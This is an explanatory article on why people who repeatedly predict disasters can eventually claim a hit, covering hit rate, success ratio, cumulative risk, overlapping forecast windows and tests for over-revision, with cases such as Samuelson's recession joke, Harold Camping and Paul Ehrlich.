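# Repeated predictions of catastrophe: why some come to look right, and how to score them

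## What it means for a catastrophe forecast to be right

A catastrophe forecast is a claim that a crash, war, pandemic or other disaster will happen within a stated time. Some forecasters make the same claim year after year, and many of them can eventually point to a disaster that did happen. The economist Paul Samuelson joked about such a record in 1966. Commentators had been citing studies in which market downturns predicted four of the last five recessions, which they took as proof that share prices give early notice of turns in the economy. Samuelson replied in *Newsweek* that this was an understatement, because Wall Street indexes had "predicted nine out of the last five recessions". O'Toole (2017), in *stock market saying*, traced the line to the 19 September issue. The numbers changed as the line spread, and Popik, in *Wall Street indexes predicted nine out of the last five recessions*,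 collected versions with eight of the last three, ten of the last three and seven of the last two.

Samuelson's count and the commentators' count can both be true. The studies checked whether shares had fallen before each recession, while Samuelson checked whether a recession followed each fall. A market that falls often will do well on the studies' test, since some fall will have come shortly before almost any recession. On Samuelson's test, at least four of the nine calls must have been wrong.

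Later data roughly support the joke. *The stock market is usually a poor predictor of recessions* (Tully, 2020) lists 11 occasions since 1937 when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 20% or more within six months. Five of those falls (in 1940, 1941, 1946, 1962 and 1987) led to no recession. Two of the other six gave no early warning, because they came in the middle of the recession that began in 2001. The index fell by more than 10% in the six months before only one of the 13 recessions Tully counted.

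### The four parts of a checkable forecast

Counting errors in this way requires forecasts that are specific enough to be wrong. A forecast can be checked if it states the event, a threshold of severity, a time window and a probability. Public forecasters often leave some of these out. The psychologist Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, described high-status pundits who seem to make bold predictions but never specify the conditions, the time frame or the likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. He contrasted them with entrants in forecasting tournaments, who must attach explicit probabilities to well-defined outcomes in well-defined time frames.

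When a forecast doesn't specify a clear event, readers can disagree about whether it came true. The intelligence company Stratfor forecast for 2006 that the crisis over Iran's nuclear programme would likely end with Tehran "eventually backing down". In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) considered how readers might judge that forecast after a negotiated settlement. One reader could say that Iran had backed down, another that its opponents had, and a third that everyone had found a way to claim success.

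The threshold sets how bad things must get for a forecast to count as right. Tully used a 20% fall in shares and found that the market had a poor record of predicting recessions. *The Behavior of Stock Returns Around N.B.E.R. Turning Points*, a study of American recessions since 1802, used an 8% fall and found one before 38 of 41 recessions, with 12 false alarms. The threshold doesn't explain the whole difference, because the two counts also cover different periods. But a commentator who never names a threshold can choose whichever record suits the argument.

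A rumour in Japan held that a great disaster would strike on 5 July 2025, but it specified almost nothing else. It came from a manga whose artist had based it on a dream. In *When Prophecy Failed in July 2025, Japan*, Sakakibara and Ozono (2026) surveyed 318 Japanese adults two days before the date and again five days after it. They asked how many casualties would count as fulfilment, from none to millions, and where the disaster could occur, from "around Japan" to anywhere in the world. After the day passed without the disaster, stronger believers allowed a longer time window but did not change their answers on casualties or place. Sakakibara and Ozono suggest that the criteria for casualties and place may have been so vague from the start that nobody needed to loosen them.

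A forecast without a time window cannot fail, because the event may always come next year. Bloomberg News' *Why are economists so bad at forecasting recessions* (2019) noted that a forecaster who constantly predicts a recession and stays vague about its timing will never miss one. An open date also affects which outcomes people remember. Madey and Gilovich's *Effect of Temporal Focus on the Recall of Expectancy-Consistent and Expectancy-Inconsistent Information* (1993) reported four experiments in which people who did not know when an expected event was due remembered confirmations better than disconfirmations, while people who knew when to look remembered the two more evenly. A likely reason is that people notice missed deadlines, which open-ended predictions don't have.

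The last part, the probability, is the one forecasters most often replace with a word. Lehner and colleagues cite a study in which readers took "likely" to mean anything from 30% to 80%. Stratfor gave an Iranian cleric a "fair chance" of election to a state body. Lehner and colleagues expect forecasters to remember such a phrase as a low probability if the event did not happen and as a high one if it did.

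They also tried to score forecasts of this sort. Readers assigned a probability to each claim in 14 published documents, based on the text rather than their own opinions, and other people who had not seen the documents judged what had happened. For the claim that Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish militant haven in northern Iraq, three readers inferred 70%, 30% and 50% from the same passage, and the two judges disagreed about whether Turkey had done it. The procedure settled 187 of the 237 claims, leaving about a fifth open. Longer-range forecasts have the same problem. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting*, a review of past forecasts for ten years ahead or more, lists imprecise wording first among the reasons why so little can be learned from them.

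### Hits, misses and false alarms

Once a forecast has all its parts, the outcome falls into one of four boxes. Weather agencies such as NOAA, the American weather and ocean service, use the same scheme to check their own forecasts. NOAA calls the last box "correct rejection", but "correct quiet year" is plainer for catastrophes that people forecast year by year.

| | The event happens | The event does not happen |
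|---|---|---|
| **Forecaster said it would** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Forecaster said it would not** | Miss | Correct quiet year |

To place a probability in one of the boxes, someone has to turn it into a yes or a no by choosing a cut-off, such as treating anything above 50% as a yes. This discards much of the information in the forecast. With that cut-off, a forecaster who gives a disaster a 5% chance every year will record a miss whenever one happens, even if 5% was exactly the right probability.

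People use the phrase "hit rate" in two senses, and Samuelson was joking about the confusion between them. The Japan Meteorological Agency (2019) defines it as the number of hits divided by the number of events that occurred. Monash University's marketing dictionary entry *Hit Rate* defines it as the number of sales as a percentage of the number of calls, which is a share of attempts. Below, *hit rate* has the meteorologists' meaning, the share of events that someone had forecast, and *success ratio* means the share of forecasts that were followed by the event.

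The hit rate (the share of catastrophes that were forecast) and the success ratio (the share of forecasts that came true) can differ widely on the same data. In *Stock-Market Crashes and Depressions*, Barro and Ursúa (2009) used long-run records for 25 countries up to 2006 to identify 195 stock-market crashes (a loss of at least 25% after inflation, sometimes over several years) and 84 depressions (a fall of at least 10% in consumption or output). They matched 58 of the crashes with 58 of the depressions. If a crash counts as a forecast of depression, the hit rate is 69% (58 of 84) and the success ratio is 30% (58 of 195).

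The Czech Hydrometeorological Institute warns in its *MAP* notes on flood forecasts that the hit rate can come close to perfect when forecasters systematically predict too many floods, because it ignores false alarms. Someone who predicts a disaster every year will always have a hit rate of 100%.

Professional economists err in the opposite direction, by failing to predict most recessions. Andrew Brigden of Fathom Consulting counted 469 downturns worldwide since 1988 and found, as Bloomberg News reported, that the International Monetary Fund's forecasts from the previous spring had foreseen just four of them. Its forecasts from the spring of the same year foresaw only 111. Private forecasters did little better. Their consensus in April of the preceding year predicted five of 153 recessions between 1992 and 2014. Compared with that record, a permanent pessimist will look perceptive.

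Some false alarms are also worth having. The Australian weather and climate research body CAWCR advises that forecasters may be justified in deliberately predicting a rare event too often when a miss is expensive, and gives fog at airports as an example. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, while a warning is a call to take precautions. An airport that prepares for fog on a morning that turns out clear loses some money, but it may still have been right to prepare. So a run of quiet years counts much more against someone who said disaster would come than against someone who said it might come and that preparing was cheap.

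### Calibration and base rates

A single outcome cannot prove a probability between 0% and 100% wrong, since a 10% chance of war is compatible with both war and peace. The usual test is calibration, which compares the probabilities stated in a collection of forecasts with how often the events happen. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Lehner and colleagues illustrate the idea with five claims from an American intelligence estimate on Iraq. Readers had assigned the claims probabilities of around 85%, and four of the five came true, a close match at 80%. But five cases are far too few to establish calibration, and catastrophes seldom provide more.

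A base rate is how often a given kind of event happens, per year or per case, in a chosen set of past cases called the reference class. Barro and Ursúa's reference class is their 25 countries, with 2,652 yearly observations in total. In that class, a country in normal times has a 3.7% chance per year of entering a depression.

Barro and Ursúa call Samuelson's joke both "extremely clever" and "extremely misleading". It is clever because crashes are much more common than depressions, and seven in ten crashes in their data came without a depression. It is misleading because a signal can be wrong most of the time and still be informative, if the event is more likely after the signal than without it. In years with no crash, the chance of entering a depression drops from 3.7% to 1.0%. These figures do not quite show that crashes predict depressions, because Barro and Ursúa paired any two that overlapped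 or fell in adjacent years, and some of the crashes will have come after the economy had already turned. The figures do show that a success ratio of 30% means little until one knows how often the event happens anyway.

### A forecaster who says the same thing every January

Suppose a forecaster announces every January, with 90% confidence, that a financial crisis will occur within the year. Everyone has agreed beforehand on what counts as a crisis, so the forecast has all four parts. The true chance of a crisis is 5% a year, though nobody involved knows this. Over 20 years, one crisis occurs, in year 14. Each forecast after the first is a restatement, meaning the same prediction made again for a later date. The final record is thirteen false alarms, one hit and then six more false alarms.

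In year 14 this forecaster looks very good. The 90% prediction is on paper with a date, and the crisis arrived within the window. A rival who correctly said 5% every January appears to have dismissed the danger, so journalists looking for someone who predicted the crisis will find only this forecaster. The thirteen earlier forecasts are on paper too, but a year without a crisis gives nobody a reason to go back and read them. The forecaster did not need any insight into year 14, since a 5% annual chance makes at least one crisis in 20 years more likely than not. Looking good after the crisis is also separate from how badly the 90% fares under a proper score.

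The example favors the forecaster, since most people who predict doom for a particular date never get a year like year 14. This is almost true by definition for the most extreme predictions. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now*, observe that apocalyptic forecasts are "observed only in their failure", because a correct one would leave nobody to record it. The public is not especially gullible either. In Sakakibara and Ozono's survey before 5 July 2025, average belief in the prophecy was 2.18 on a seven-point scale, and five of the 318 respondents gave it a 5 or more.

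Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue, in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, that a correct call on an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement, because forecasters who weigh all the evidence seldom make such calls. Audiences tend to take a correct call as a sign of good judgement. Travellers took the Japanese prophecy seriously largely because the 1999 edition of the same manga had warned of a major disaster in March 2011, the month of the great Tohoku earthquake, according to The Week's *A manga predicting a natural disaster is affecting tourism to Japan*. Sakakibara and Ozono cite reports that tourist arrivals from Hong Kong fell by more than 30% as the new date approached.

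## How repeating a forecast raises the chance of an eventual hit

A forecaster who predicts a crisis every January has a new chance of being right each year. The annual hazard is the probability that the event happens this year, given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative risk is the probability that it happens at least once over several years. Over enough years, a small annual hazard adds up to a large cumulative risk.

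### From annual hazard to cumulative risk

The cumulative risk of an event is 100% minus the chance that it never happens during the period. Suppose 1,000 countries each have a 5% chance of a financial crisis every year, and one forecaster in each predicts a crisis every January. In the first year about 50 countries have a crisis and 950 do not. In the second year 5% of those 950 have their first crisis, which leaves about 902 without one. At the same rate, about 599 are still without a crisis after ten years and 358 after twenty. So about 40% of the forecasters have had at least one hit after ten years, and 64% after twenty.

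With p for the annual hazard and T for the number of years, the cumulative risk P is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^T

Here 1 − p is the chance of one quiet year, and (1 − p)^T is the chance of T quiet years in a row. The formula assumes that p stays the same and that one year's outcome has no effect on the next. McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird (2009) derive it the same way in *Understanding cumulative risk*, using a drug with a 5% yearly risk of a harmful side effect, which gives a risk of just over 22% over five years.

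Much smaller risks also add up over time. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that a 1% annual chance of nuclear war would mean a 63% chance of at least one in a century, though they do not assume that 1% is the right figure. The same calculation applies to a "100-year flood", a river flow that is exceeded once a century on average. *Characters matter*, a study of flood messages, notes that the term can understate the risk, because the chance of a flood grows with the period considered.

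Tetlock and colleagues describe two shortcuts that people use instead of the formula. One is to add up the yearly figures, so that a 5% yearly risk comes to 100% after twenty years and 105% after twenty-one, which cannot be a probability. Adding goes wrong because it counts a country twice if it has crises in two different years. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) gives the breakdown for a house with a 1% chance of flooding each year over 50 years: 60% for no flood, 31% for one, 8% for two and 1% for three or more. Adding gives 50%, which matches the average of 0.5 floods per house, but only about 40% of such houses flood at all.

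Averaging, by contrast, understates the chance of an eventual hit. The average of twenty yearly chances of 5% is 5%, and it would still be 5% after a thousand years, because it is the chance of a hit in a single year rather than over the whole period.

*Zeno at the Steering Wheel* (2009) discusses a puzzle about risks of this kind. A driver's chance of crashing in the next minute does not depend on the hours already driven, yet someone who plans to drive more faces a greater overall risk. The paper gives the overall risk as 1 − e^(−fT), where f is the frequency of crashes and T the total driving time, which is the compounding formula for a risk that runs continuously instead of year by year. Both facts hold because the overall risk is estimated before any of the driving. In the same way, the forecaster's 64% applies only at the start of the twenty years. After nineteen quiet years, the chance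 of a crisis in the last one is still 5%.

### The wait for a first hit

If each forecast independently has probability p of being a hit, the average number of false alarms before the first hit is (1 − p)/p. To see why, call this average W. With probability p, the first forecast is a hit and there are no false alarms. With probability 1 − p, it is a false alarm, and an average of W more follow. So W = (1 − p)(1 + W), which gives W = (1 − p)/p. For yearly forecasts, the average is 19 false alarms if p is 5% and 99 if p is 1%.

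Individual waits differ widely from the average. With a 5% annual hazard, about 23% of forecasters have a hit within five years, and just over half have one within fourteen. About one in ten is still waiting after 45 years.

Repeating a forecast raises the chance of at least one hit, but it does not raise the expected success ratio, the share of forecasts that come true. If each yearly forecast has a 5% chance of coming true, a forecaster who makes 20 can expect one hit and a forecaster who makes 100 can expect five, which is 5% in both cases. Stopping after a hit can make forecasters look better than this. If every forecaster retired immediately after a first hit, their individual success ratios would average about 16%, because the few who were right on the first or second attempt would retire with ratios of 100% or 50%. All their forecasts counted together would still have a success ratio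 of about 5%.

### Overlapping windows

A forecaster can also improve their record by allowing more time for each forecast. If the chance of a crisis is 5% each year, "a crisis within ten years" has a 40% chance of coming true. A forecaster who repeats it every January has ten such forecasts open by the tenth January, and a single crisis that year would make all ten true.

In the example of a single crisis in year 14 of 20, the forecaster who predicted a crisis "this year" every January was right once in twenty forecasts. A rival who said "within ten years" every January would have done much better with no better information. The rival's forecasts from years 1 to 4 would have expired before the crisis, those from years 5 to 14 would all have come true, and those from years 15 to 20 would still be open when the twenty years ended. The rival would therefore have been right in ten of fourteen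 settled forecasts, or 71%, all because of the same crisis.

Each of these statements may be reasonable. Someone who gave each one a probability of 40% would be right to do so, and over several centuries about 40% of them would come true. But counting ten hits as ten successes is a mistake, because they all depended on one event. False alarms also cluster, so the same forecaster would look hopeless after a run of quiet decades. A fairer count uses windows that don't overlap. The rival then has two forecasts, for years 1 to 10 and years 11 to 20, and one of them came true.

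### Many forecasters, one hit

The public can hear from someone who was right even if nobody repeats a forecast. Suppose 100 people each predict a different disaster for the coming year, each disaster has a 2% chance, and the disasters are independent. The chance that all 100 are wrong is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one is right is about 87%. On average two are right, and the chance that two or more are is about 60%.

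The calculation for many forecasters in one year is the same as for one forecaster over many years, and the total number of predictions is the number of people multiplied by the number of years. If the same 100 people make fresh predictions the next year, the chance that at least one of them is right at least once in the two years rises to 98%. Being right in both years is much less likely, with a chance of 1 in 2,500 for each forecaster and about 4% for at least one of the 100. Among many thousands of forecasters, though, a few would be right both times by luck.

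The figure of 87% depends on the disasters being independent. If all 100 people predict the same disaster, the chance that any of them is right is only 2%, but all 100 are right if it happens. Real forecasts fall between these cases, since a war may cause a financial crisis, and commentators tend to worry about the same few things in a given year. More overlap lowers the chance that anyone is right, but raises the number of people who are right when a predicted disaster happens.

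### Constant, rising and falling hazards

The examples so far use a constant hazard. When the hazard changes from year to year, the chance of no event over the whole period is the product of each year's chance of no event. The table compares three hazards that all start at 5%. One stays constant, one rises by a tenth of its value each year, and one falls by a tenth of its value each year.

| Annual hazard | In year 20 | Cumulative risk, 10 years | Cumulative risk, 20 years | Chance that it ever happens |
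|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Constant** | 5% | 40% | 64% | Approaches 100% |
| **Rising by a tenth a year** | 31% | 57% | 96% | 100% |
| **Falling by a tenth a year** | 0.7% | 28% | 36% | 40% |

If the hazard is constant, it is reasonable to keep giving the same probability every year, however many quiet years have passed. A forecaster who says 5% each January has no reason to stop after nineteen years without a crisis. Raising the figure because a crisis seems overdue would be the gambler's fallacy.

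When a hazard rises over time, a forecaster should not only keep repeating the forecast but also raise its probability. Ageing is the clearest case, because a person's chance of dying within the year grows with age. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* adds the example of a patient who takes larger and larger doses of an untested drug, and contrasts both cases with a warning of dictatorship repeated at every election, where nothing makes the chance grow. Calling an event "overdue" makes sense when the hazard is rising. Forecasters of financial crashes and earthquakes often rely on this idea when they point to mounting debt or to stress building up in a fault. But for the argument to hold, the debt or stress must raise the hazard from year to year, which is harder to show than that it has accumulated.

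A hazard may also fall because people adapt, for example by building flood defences, regulating banks or vaccinating. Repeating the original 5% then becomes less accurate every year. In the table, the forecaster has a 60% chance of never being right, even with unlimited time. Continuing to make the forecast is reasonable in this case only if the stated probability falls with the hazard. The warning may have prompted the precautions, in which case it was useful even though the forecast failed.

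It can be hard to tell in advance whether a society's reaction will raise or lower the hazard. Tetlock and colleagues point out that states that see nuclear deterrence as fragile might support disarmament or speed up their own weapons programmes.

### How people judge cumulative risk

Psychologists have found that most people cannot do these sums without help. McCloy and colleagues describe four studies that Doyle published in 1997, some about contraception and some about natural disasters. One scenario gave a house a 0.5% chance per year of being hit by a natural hazard, and participants estimated the chance of at least one hit over periods from one month to 50 years. In the natural-hazard problems, 16% of participants did not see that this chance should grow steadily with time. Nobody used the correct method. The most common approach was to multiply the yearly figure by the number of years,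 which gave some participants probabilities above 100%.

Multiplying the annual chance by the number of years gives nearly the right answer when the hazard is small. For Doyle's house it gives 25% over 50 years, when the correct figure is 22%. But at 5% a year over 20 years, it wrongly makes a crisis certain. Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) offer a general reason for such mistakes. People tend to combine pieces of information by adding them, while many rules of probability require multiplication.

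Other people hardly adjust for time. In *Cumulative risk judgments and choice*, De La Maza, Azevedo and colleagues ran an online survey in which participants judged flood risk and made choices about insurance. One group severely underestimated the cumulative risk, and the other moderately overestimated it. Those who underestimated it also took more risks in their insurance choices.

*Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation* reports an average underestimate of only 2.5 percentage points in a quiz on the chance of meeting an infected person at events of different sizes, but this average hides large errors in both directions. Experience in judging risk does not remove the problem. Tetlock and colleagues questioned political forecasters in 1988 and 1997, and most of those who gave a chance of 10% or more for the first five years raised their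 estimates too little for longer periods.

Some people assume that a rare event will never happen. *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta* reports that 28% of the homeowners studied in postcode areas at risk of flooding expected that a flood would never reach their present address. Strong Dutch flood defences make the yearly chance of a flood low, but not zero.

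These experiments did not measure how much credit people give a forecaster after a hit, but they suggest why a hit might impress people too much. A listener who thinks that a 5% yearly risk stays at about 5% over twenty years will believe, when the crisis comes, that a forecaster with no insight had only a 5% chance of being right. If a forecaster with real insight was certain to be right, the hit looks 20 times as likely with insight as without it. The uninformed forecaster's true chance was 64%, so the hit is only about 1.6 times as likely with insight. A listener who multiplies 5% by twenty makes the opposite error, thinking that a crisis was certain and that the hit is therefore no evidence of insight.

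Telling people the cumulative probability can change what they do. Chaudhry and colleagues ran six online experiments in which participants chose between a small certain loss and a 1% chance of a large one. In the second, 2,076 people decided in each of 15 rounds whether to insure a house against flooding. Insurance cost 450 units of an invented currency, and an uninsured flood cost 45,000. One in 100 participants, chosen at random, received real money based on one round. Some participants learned that the chance of a flood was 1% a year, and others learned the equivalent 30-year figure, a 26% chance of at least one flood. In the first round, 62% of those who saw the 1% figure bought insurance, and the rate was 15 percentage points higher among those who saw 26%. The gap persisted over the later rounds, though it may have narrowed slightly. Among 1,019 people who lived in flood-prone areas,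 the effect was smaller, at 6 points.

In the second experiment, participants were about 7 points less likely to buy insurance in the round after an early flood, as if another flood had become less likely, even though the hazard had not changed. There was almost no such drop after a late flood.

A large cumulative risk can also seem implausible when nobody explains it. For *Narrative visualizations* (2025), Fansher, Walls and colleagues recruited 1,592 Americans the day before Thanksgiving in 2020 and analysed the answers of the 532 who planned to eat with people from outside their home. Some of the 532 saw only a bar chart, which put the risk of COVID-19 transmission at a dinner for ten at 40% if 4% of the community was infected. Their estimates of the risk rose, but their average concern fell by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. The experimenters got 40% by adding 4% ten times, whereas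 the compounding formula gives 34%.

Working through the years one at a time seems to help more with the calculation. McCloy and colleagues gave 37 people, most of them undergraduates, three problems with a yearly risk of 10%, 20% or 30% and asked for each year's figures in turn. About half the participants were asked about the people who had so far escaped harm, as in the example of the 1,000 countries. They averaged 22.0 correct answers out of 24, compared with 15.4 for the others. Stating the risk as "30 out of every 100 people" instead of "30%" made no reliable difference. Each group had only nine or ten people, but even the less successful participants did much better than those in earlier studies.

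## How dates, thresholds and wording change between restatements

Repetition alone makes an eventual hit more likely, but many people who repeat predictions of disaster also change them. They set a later date, accept a different event in place of the one they predicted, or reinterpret what they meant. An honest forecaster would make some of these changes as time passes, but others make a failed forecast look like a success.

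### Dates that stay about 20 years away

Carnegie Mellon University researchers Rode and Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate-caused apocalypse made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of them (61%) had passed their dates without the predicted disaster, according to the university's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). The average time between prediction and predicted disaster barely changed, from 22 years for the 11 predictions made before 2000 to 21 years for the 68 made later.

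About 43% of the predictions mentioned no uncertainty about the date. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, while non-scientists did so in less than half of theirs. Rode and Fischbeck used the number of search results to measure how visible each forecast was online, and those that mentioned no uncertainty tended to have more. They suggest that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against science. Whatever the reason, a reader who looks for climate predictions online will tend to find the most confident ones first, and scientists made relatively few of those.

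Rode and Fischbeck (2019) say they compiled *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions* from online sources and internet searches, so predictions that nobody remembered are probably missing. The time allowed before catastrophe also varied widely around the average of 21 years. At most 11 of the 48 expired predictions date from before 2000, so at least 37 of the 68 later ones had expired by the end of 2020. More than half of the later predictions therefore put catastrophe 20 years away or less, and some much longer ones raised the average.

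Some of the dates were deadlines for action. Rode's example is Prince Charles, who repeatedly warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" if people did not act, and gave a new date once the old one had passed. A defender could fairly reply that such a date marks the point after which nobody can prevent the collapse, so the absence of a collapse just after the deadline does not refute the warning. But that reading leaves no date on which anyone could check the claim, and anyone who sets a later deadline concedes that the earlier one was wrong.

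Forecasters can keep moving a predicted date back in good faith. If an event has a constant 5% chance of happening each year, the average wait for it is always 20 years, so honest forecasters in 1980, 2000 and 2020 could all have said "about 20 years" and been right about the risk. They could not have been confident of the date, because there is a 13% chance that the event takes more than 40 years. A constant risk therefore doesn't justify forecasts that mentioned no uncertainty.

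### When a new date contradicts the old one

Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster a 90% chance of happening in the next 20 years, with each year equally likely. Out of 1,000 imagined worlds, 900 have the disaster, 45 in each year, and 100 don't. Ten quiet years rule out the 450 worlds where it would have happened by then. The disaster is still to come in 450 of the remaining 550 worlds, so the forecaster must now give it an 82% chance of happening in the next ten years.

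| Quiet years so far | Chance of the disaster in the rest of the 20 years | Chance in the coming year |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 90% | 4.5% |
| **5** | 87% | 5.8% |
| **10** | 82% | 8.2% |
| **15** | 69% | 14% |
| **19** | 31% | 31% |

The two columns of probabilities move in opposite directions, which makes mistakes easy. As the deadline approaches, the forecaster is right to sound more worried about the coming year, but should become less confident that the disaster will happen before the deadline. The probability of a disaster before the deadline falls slowly at first, so someone who still says 90% after ten years may not notice the error.

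Staying at 90% is consistent if something else has raised the risk. The ten quiet years cut the odds of a disaster within the window from 9 to 1 down to 4.5 to 1. To return to 9 to 1, the forecaster needs news that is twice as likely if the disaster is coming as if it isn't.

A forecaster who gave a 90% chance of catastrophe within 20 years may, after 20 quiet years, give 90% for the next 20. Without new evidence, this is consistent only if the forecaster would have given 99% for the full 40 years at the start. Someone who would have given 92% for the 40 years had put only 2 of the remaining 10 percentage points on years 21 to 40, and should now give 20%. Asking for the longer-range figure at the start makes it possible to check this later.

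A forecaster who believes the chance of disaster is always about 11% a year can keep repeating "90% within 20 years" without contradicting earlier forecasts. But on that belief there was only a 10% chance of getting through the first 20 years without a disaster, and a 1% chance of getting through 40. Years without a disaster are therefore evidence against both the original forecast and the repeated one.

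### Testing whether revisions move too much

A forecaster may also revise a probability many times before the date arrives. An outsider cannot easily judge whether each revision was justified without knowing how much each piece of news should have changed the probability. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, found a way to check a series of revisions without knowing this.

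Their test compares two quantities. The first is movement, which is the sum of the squared changes in the probability at each revision. The second is the fall in uncertainty, where the uncertainty of a probability p is p(1 − p). This is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%. For someone who revises correctly, the two quantities are equal on average. People who keep changing their minds should, on average, be learning something that brings them closer to certainty.

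If a crisis has a 10% chance of occurring each year, a forecaster asked whether one will occur within two years starts at 19%. The series of forecasts can then go three ways, depending on whether the first crisis comes in the first year, the second year, or neither.

| What happens | Chance | Stated probability | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crisis in the first year** | 10% | 19%, then 100% | 0.656 |
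| **Quiet year, then a crisis** | 9% | 19%, 10%, then 100% | 0.818 |
| **Two quiet years** | 81% | 19%, 10%, then 0% | 0.018 |

The average movement, weighted by probability, is 0.154. The initial uncertainty is 0.19 × 0.81, also 0.154, and it falls to zero by the end. Average movement therefore equals the fall in uncertainty, although the two differ in every row.

If the probability moves from p to q, the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). Someone who expects their probability to be higher tomorrow should raise it today, so the average value of q must be p, and the expression averages zero.

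A forecaster who holds 90% until the deadline passes and then drops to 0% produces a movement of 0.81, nine times the initial uncertainty of 0.09. One such case could be bad luck, but four separate failures would produce a movement of 3.24 when 0.36 was expected. Augenblick and Rabin advise applying their main test only to data with a total movement of at least 3, so four failures would be just enough.

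The test also applies to forecasters who swing with the headlines. A forecaster who starts at 50% and revises correctly has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.07. One who starts at 50% and then alternates between 30% and 70% passes 2.07 at the fourteenth change. Each swing looks reasonable on its own, but an outsider can apply the test without judging the news behind any of them.

Even practised forecasters change their forecasts too much. Augenblick and Rabin examined more than 3,000 people's forecasts on nearly 300 geopolitical questions from 2011 to 2014 and found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. After removing very rapid changes, they found that sports prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, moved about as much as the fall in uncertainty justified. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) applies the same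 principle and reports that people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. A quiet year is weak evidence against a 20-year forecast, and a missed deadline is strong evidence. If forecasters of disaster follow the same pattern, they will tend to react too little to missed deadlines.

The test cannot show from a single series that a forecaster moved too little, because beliefs that approach certainty in tiny steps can be rational. It also requires the question to stay the same throughout. A forecaster who replaces "by 1994" with "by 2011" starts a new series, and the test will count the failure of the first only if someone records it as ending at zero.

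### A new date, or a new meaning for the old one

Harold Camping, who ran the Christian broadcaster Family Radio, made a tentative prediction for 1988, then announced that Christ would return between 15 and 27 September 1994. He was "more than 99 percent sure" of the later date, according to The Better Letter's *Forecasting Follies 2025*. On 28 September he admitted to Christianity Today (1994) that the date had been inaccurate. He said he had misunderstood the importance of a Jewish feast, and that Christ should still come before the end of the year. He added that the delay could be a blessing, because it might show who had truly converted.

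His next date was 21 May 2011, which Family Radio advertised on 5,000 billboards. This time he expected a great earthquake in May, followed by months of death until the world ended in October. When the earthquake did not happen, Camping kept the date but reinterpreted it as an invisible, spiritual judgement. Duff-Brown (2011), in *Apocalypse redux*, reported Camping's new position that God's judgement and salvation had been completed that day and that the physical world would end on 21 October.

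October had been part of Camping's forecast all along, although news reports often described it as a replacement date. He replaced the earthquake predicted for May with an event that nobody could observe. This made the May prediction impossible to disprove, but the October prediction could still be tested and it failed.

In March 2012 Camping wrote to his followers that "we were wrong about the timing", and said that Family Radio had no interest in considering another date. KQED's *Harold Camping Says Oops, My Bad; Full Text of Letter to Followers* (2012) reproduces the letter. He called the prediction a sin, but argued that God had used it to acquaint the whole world with the Bible. Publicity could be a reason to issue a warning, but it doesn't affect whether the forecast was true. Camping separated the two better than many secular forecasters do, because he claimed the publicity as a benefit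 and still admitted the error.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who died in 2026, never made a comparable concession. His 1968 bestseller, *The Population Bomb*, opened by predicting that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. In 1969 he said that without extreme luck everybody would "disappear in a cloud of blue steam in 20 years". The Better Letter, a newsletter hostile to Ehrlich, reports that he moved the dates in later editions of the book. It also reports that he called the collapse of civilisation a "near certainty" in 2018 and said on television in 2023 that the next few decades would end the kind of civilisation people were used to.

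The threshold changed along with the date, from mass starvation within a decade to the end of a kind of civilisation within "the next few decades". The first prediction is easy to check, and starvation did not happen on the scale he predicted. The world's death rate fell from 13.5 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 7.7, and the undernourished share of the population fell from 33% to under 9%. The second is much harder to check, because the end of a kind of civilisation is hard to recognise and the period has no clear end date.

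Ehrlich replied that the book's most serious flaw was that it was "much too optimistic about the future". He was treating the 1968 forecast as a general claim that humanity was in trouble, which later bad news could support. Another common defence is that an alarming forecast fails because people act on it. Ehrlich had ruled that out in 1968, when he wrote that the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Opinion about him remains divided. In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Demsas (2026) objected to a tribute in a leading scientific journal that called him a visionary.

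### The right outcome with the wrong cause and date

The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik predicted in his essay *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, published in the West in 1970, that the regime would fall between 1980 and 1985, exhausted by a war with China. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, six years after his window ended, and there was no such war.

Amalrik's defenders have a stronger case than most. The political scientist Charles King, in an essay that Al Majalla reprinted from *Foreign Affairs*, wrote that Amalrik's accuracy "probably deserves a prize". Amalrik expected the national minorities to break away first in the Baltic area, the Caucasus and Ukraine, and later in Central Asia. King calls this sequence exactly correct. Amalrik also expected independent states to emerge, Russia to lead a loose commonwealth, and the Baltic republics to join a European federation. When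 Amalrik wrote, many Western observers thought the Soviet and capitalist systems were growing more alike.

The war with China that Amalrik predicted never happened, so King and other admirers substitute another war. King suggests that the Soviet war in Afghanistan was "a good stand-in" because it was long and exhausting and damaged the government's legitimacy. Window on Eurasia (2009) reports a similar view from the commentator Shelin, who thought the Afghan war "was enough". The problem is that both made the substitution after the Soviet Union collapsed. If it had survived, few people would have cited Afghanistan as proof that Amalrik had foreseen a war with China. If he had predicted "any draining foreign war", the claim would have been easier to satisfy and would have deserved less credit.

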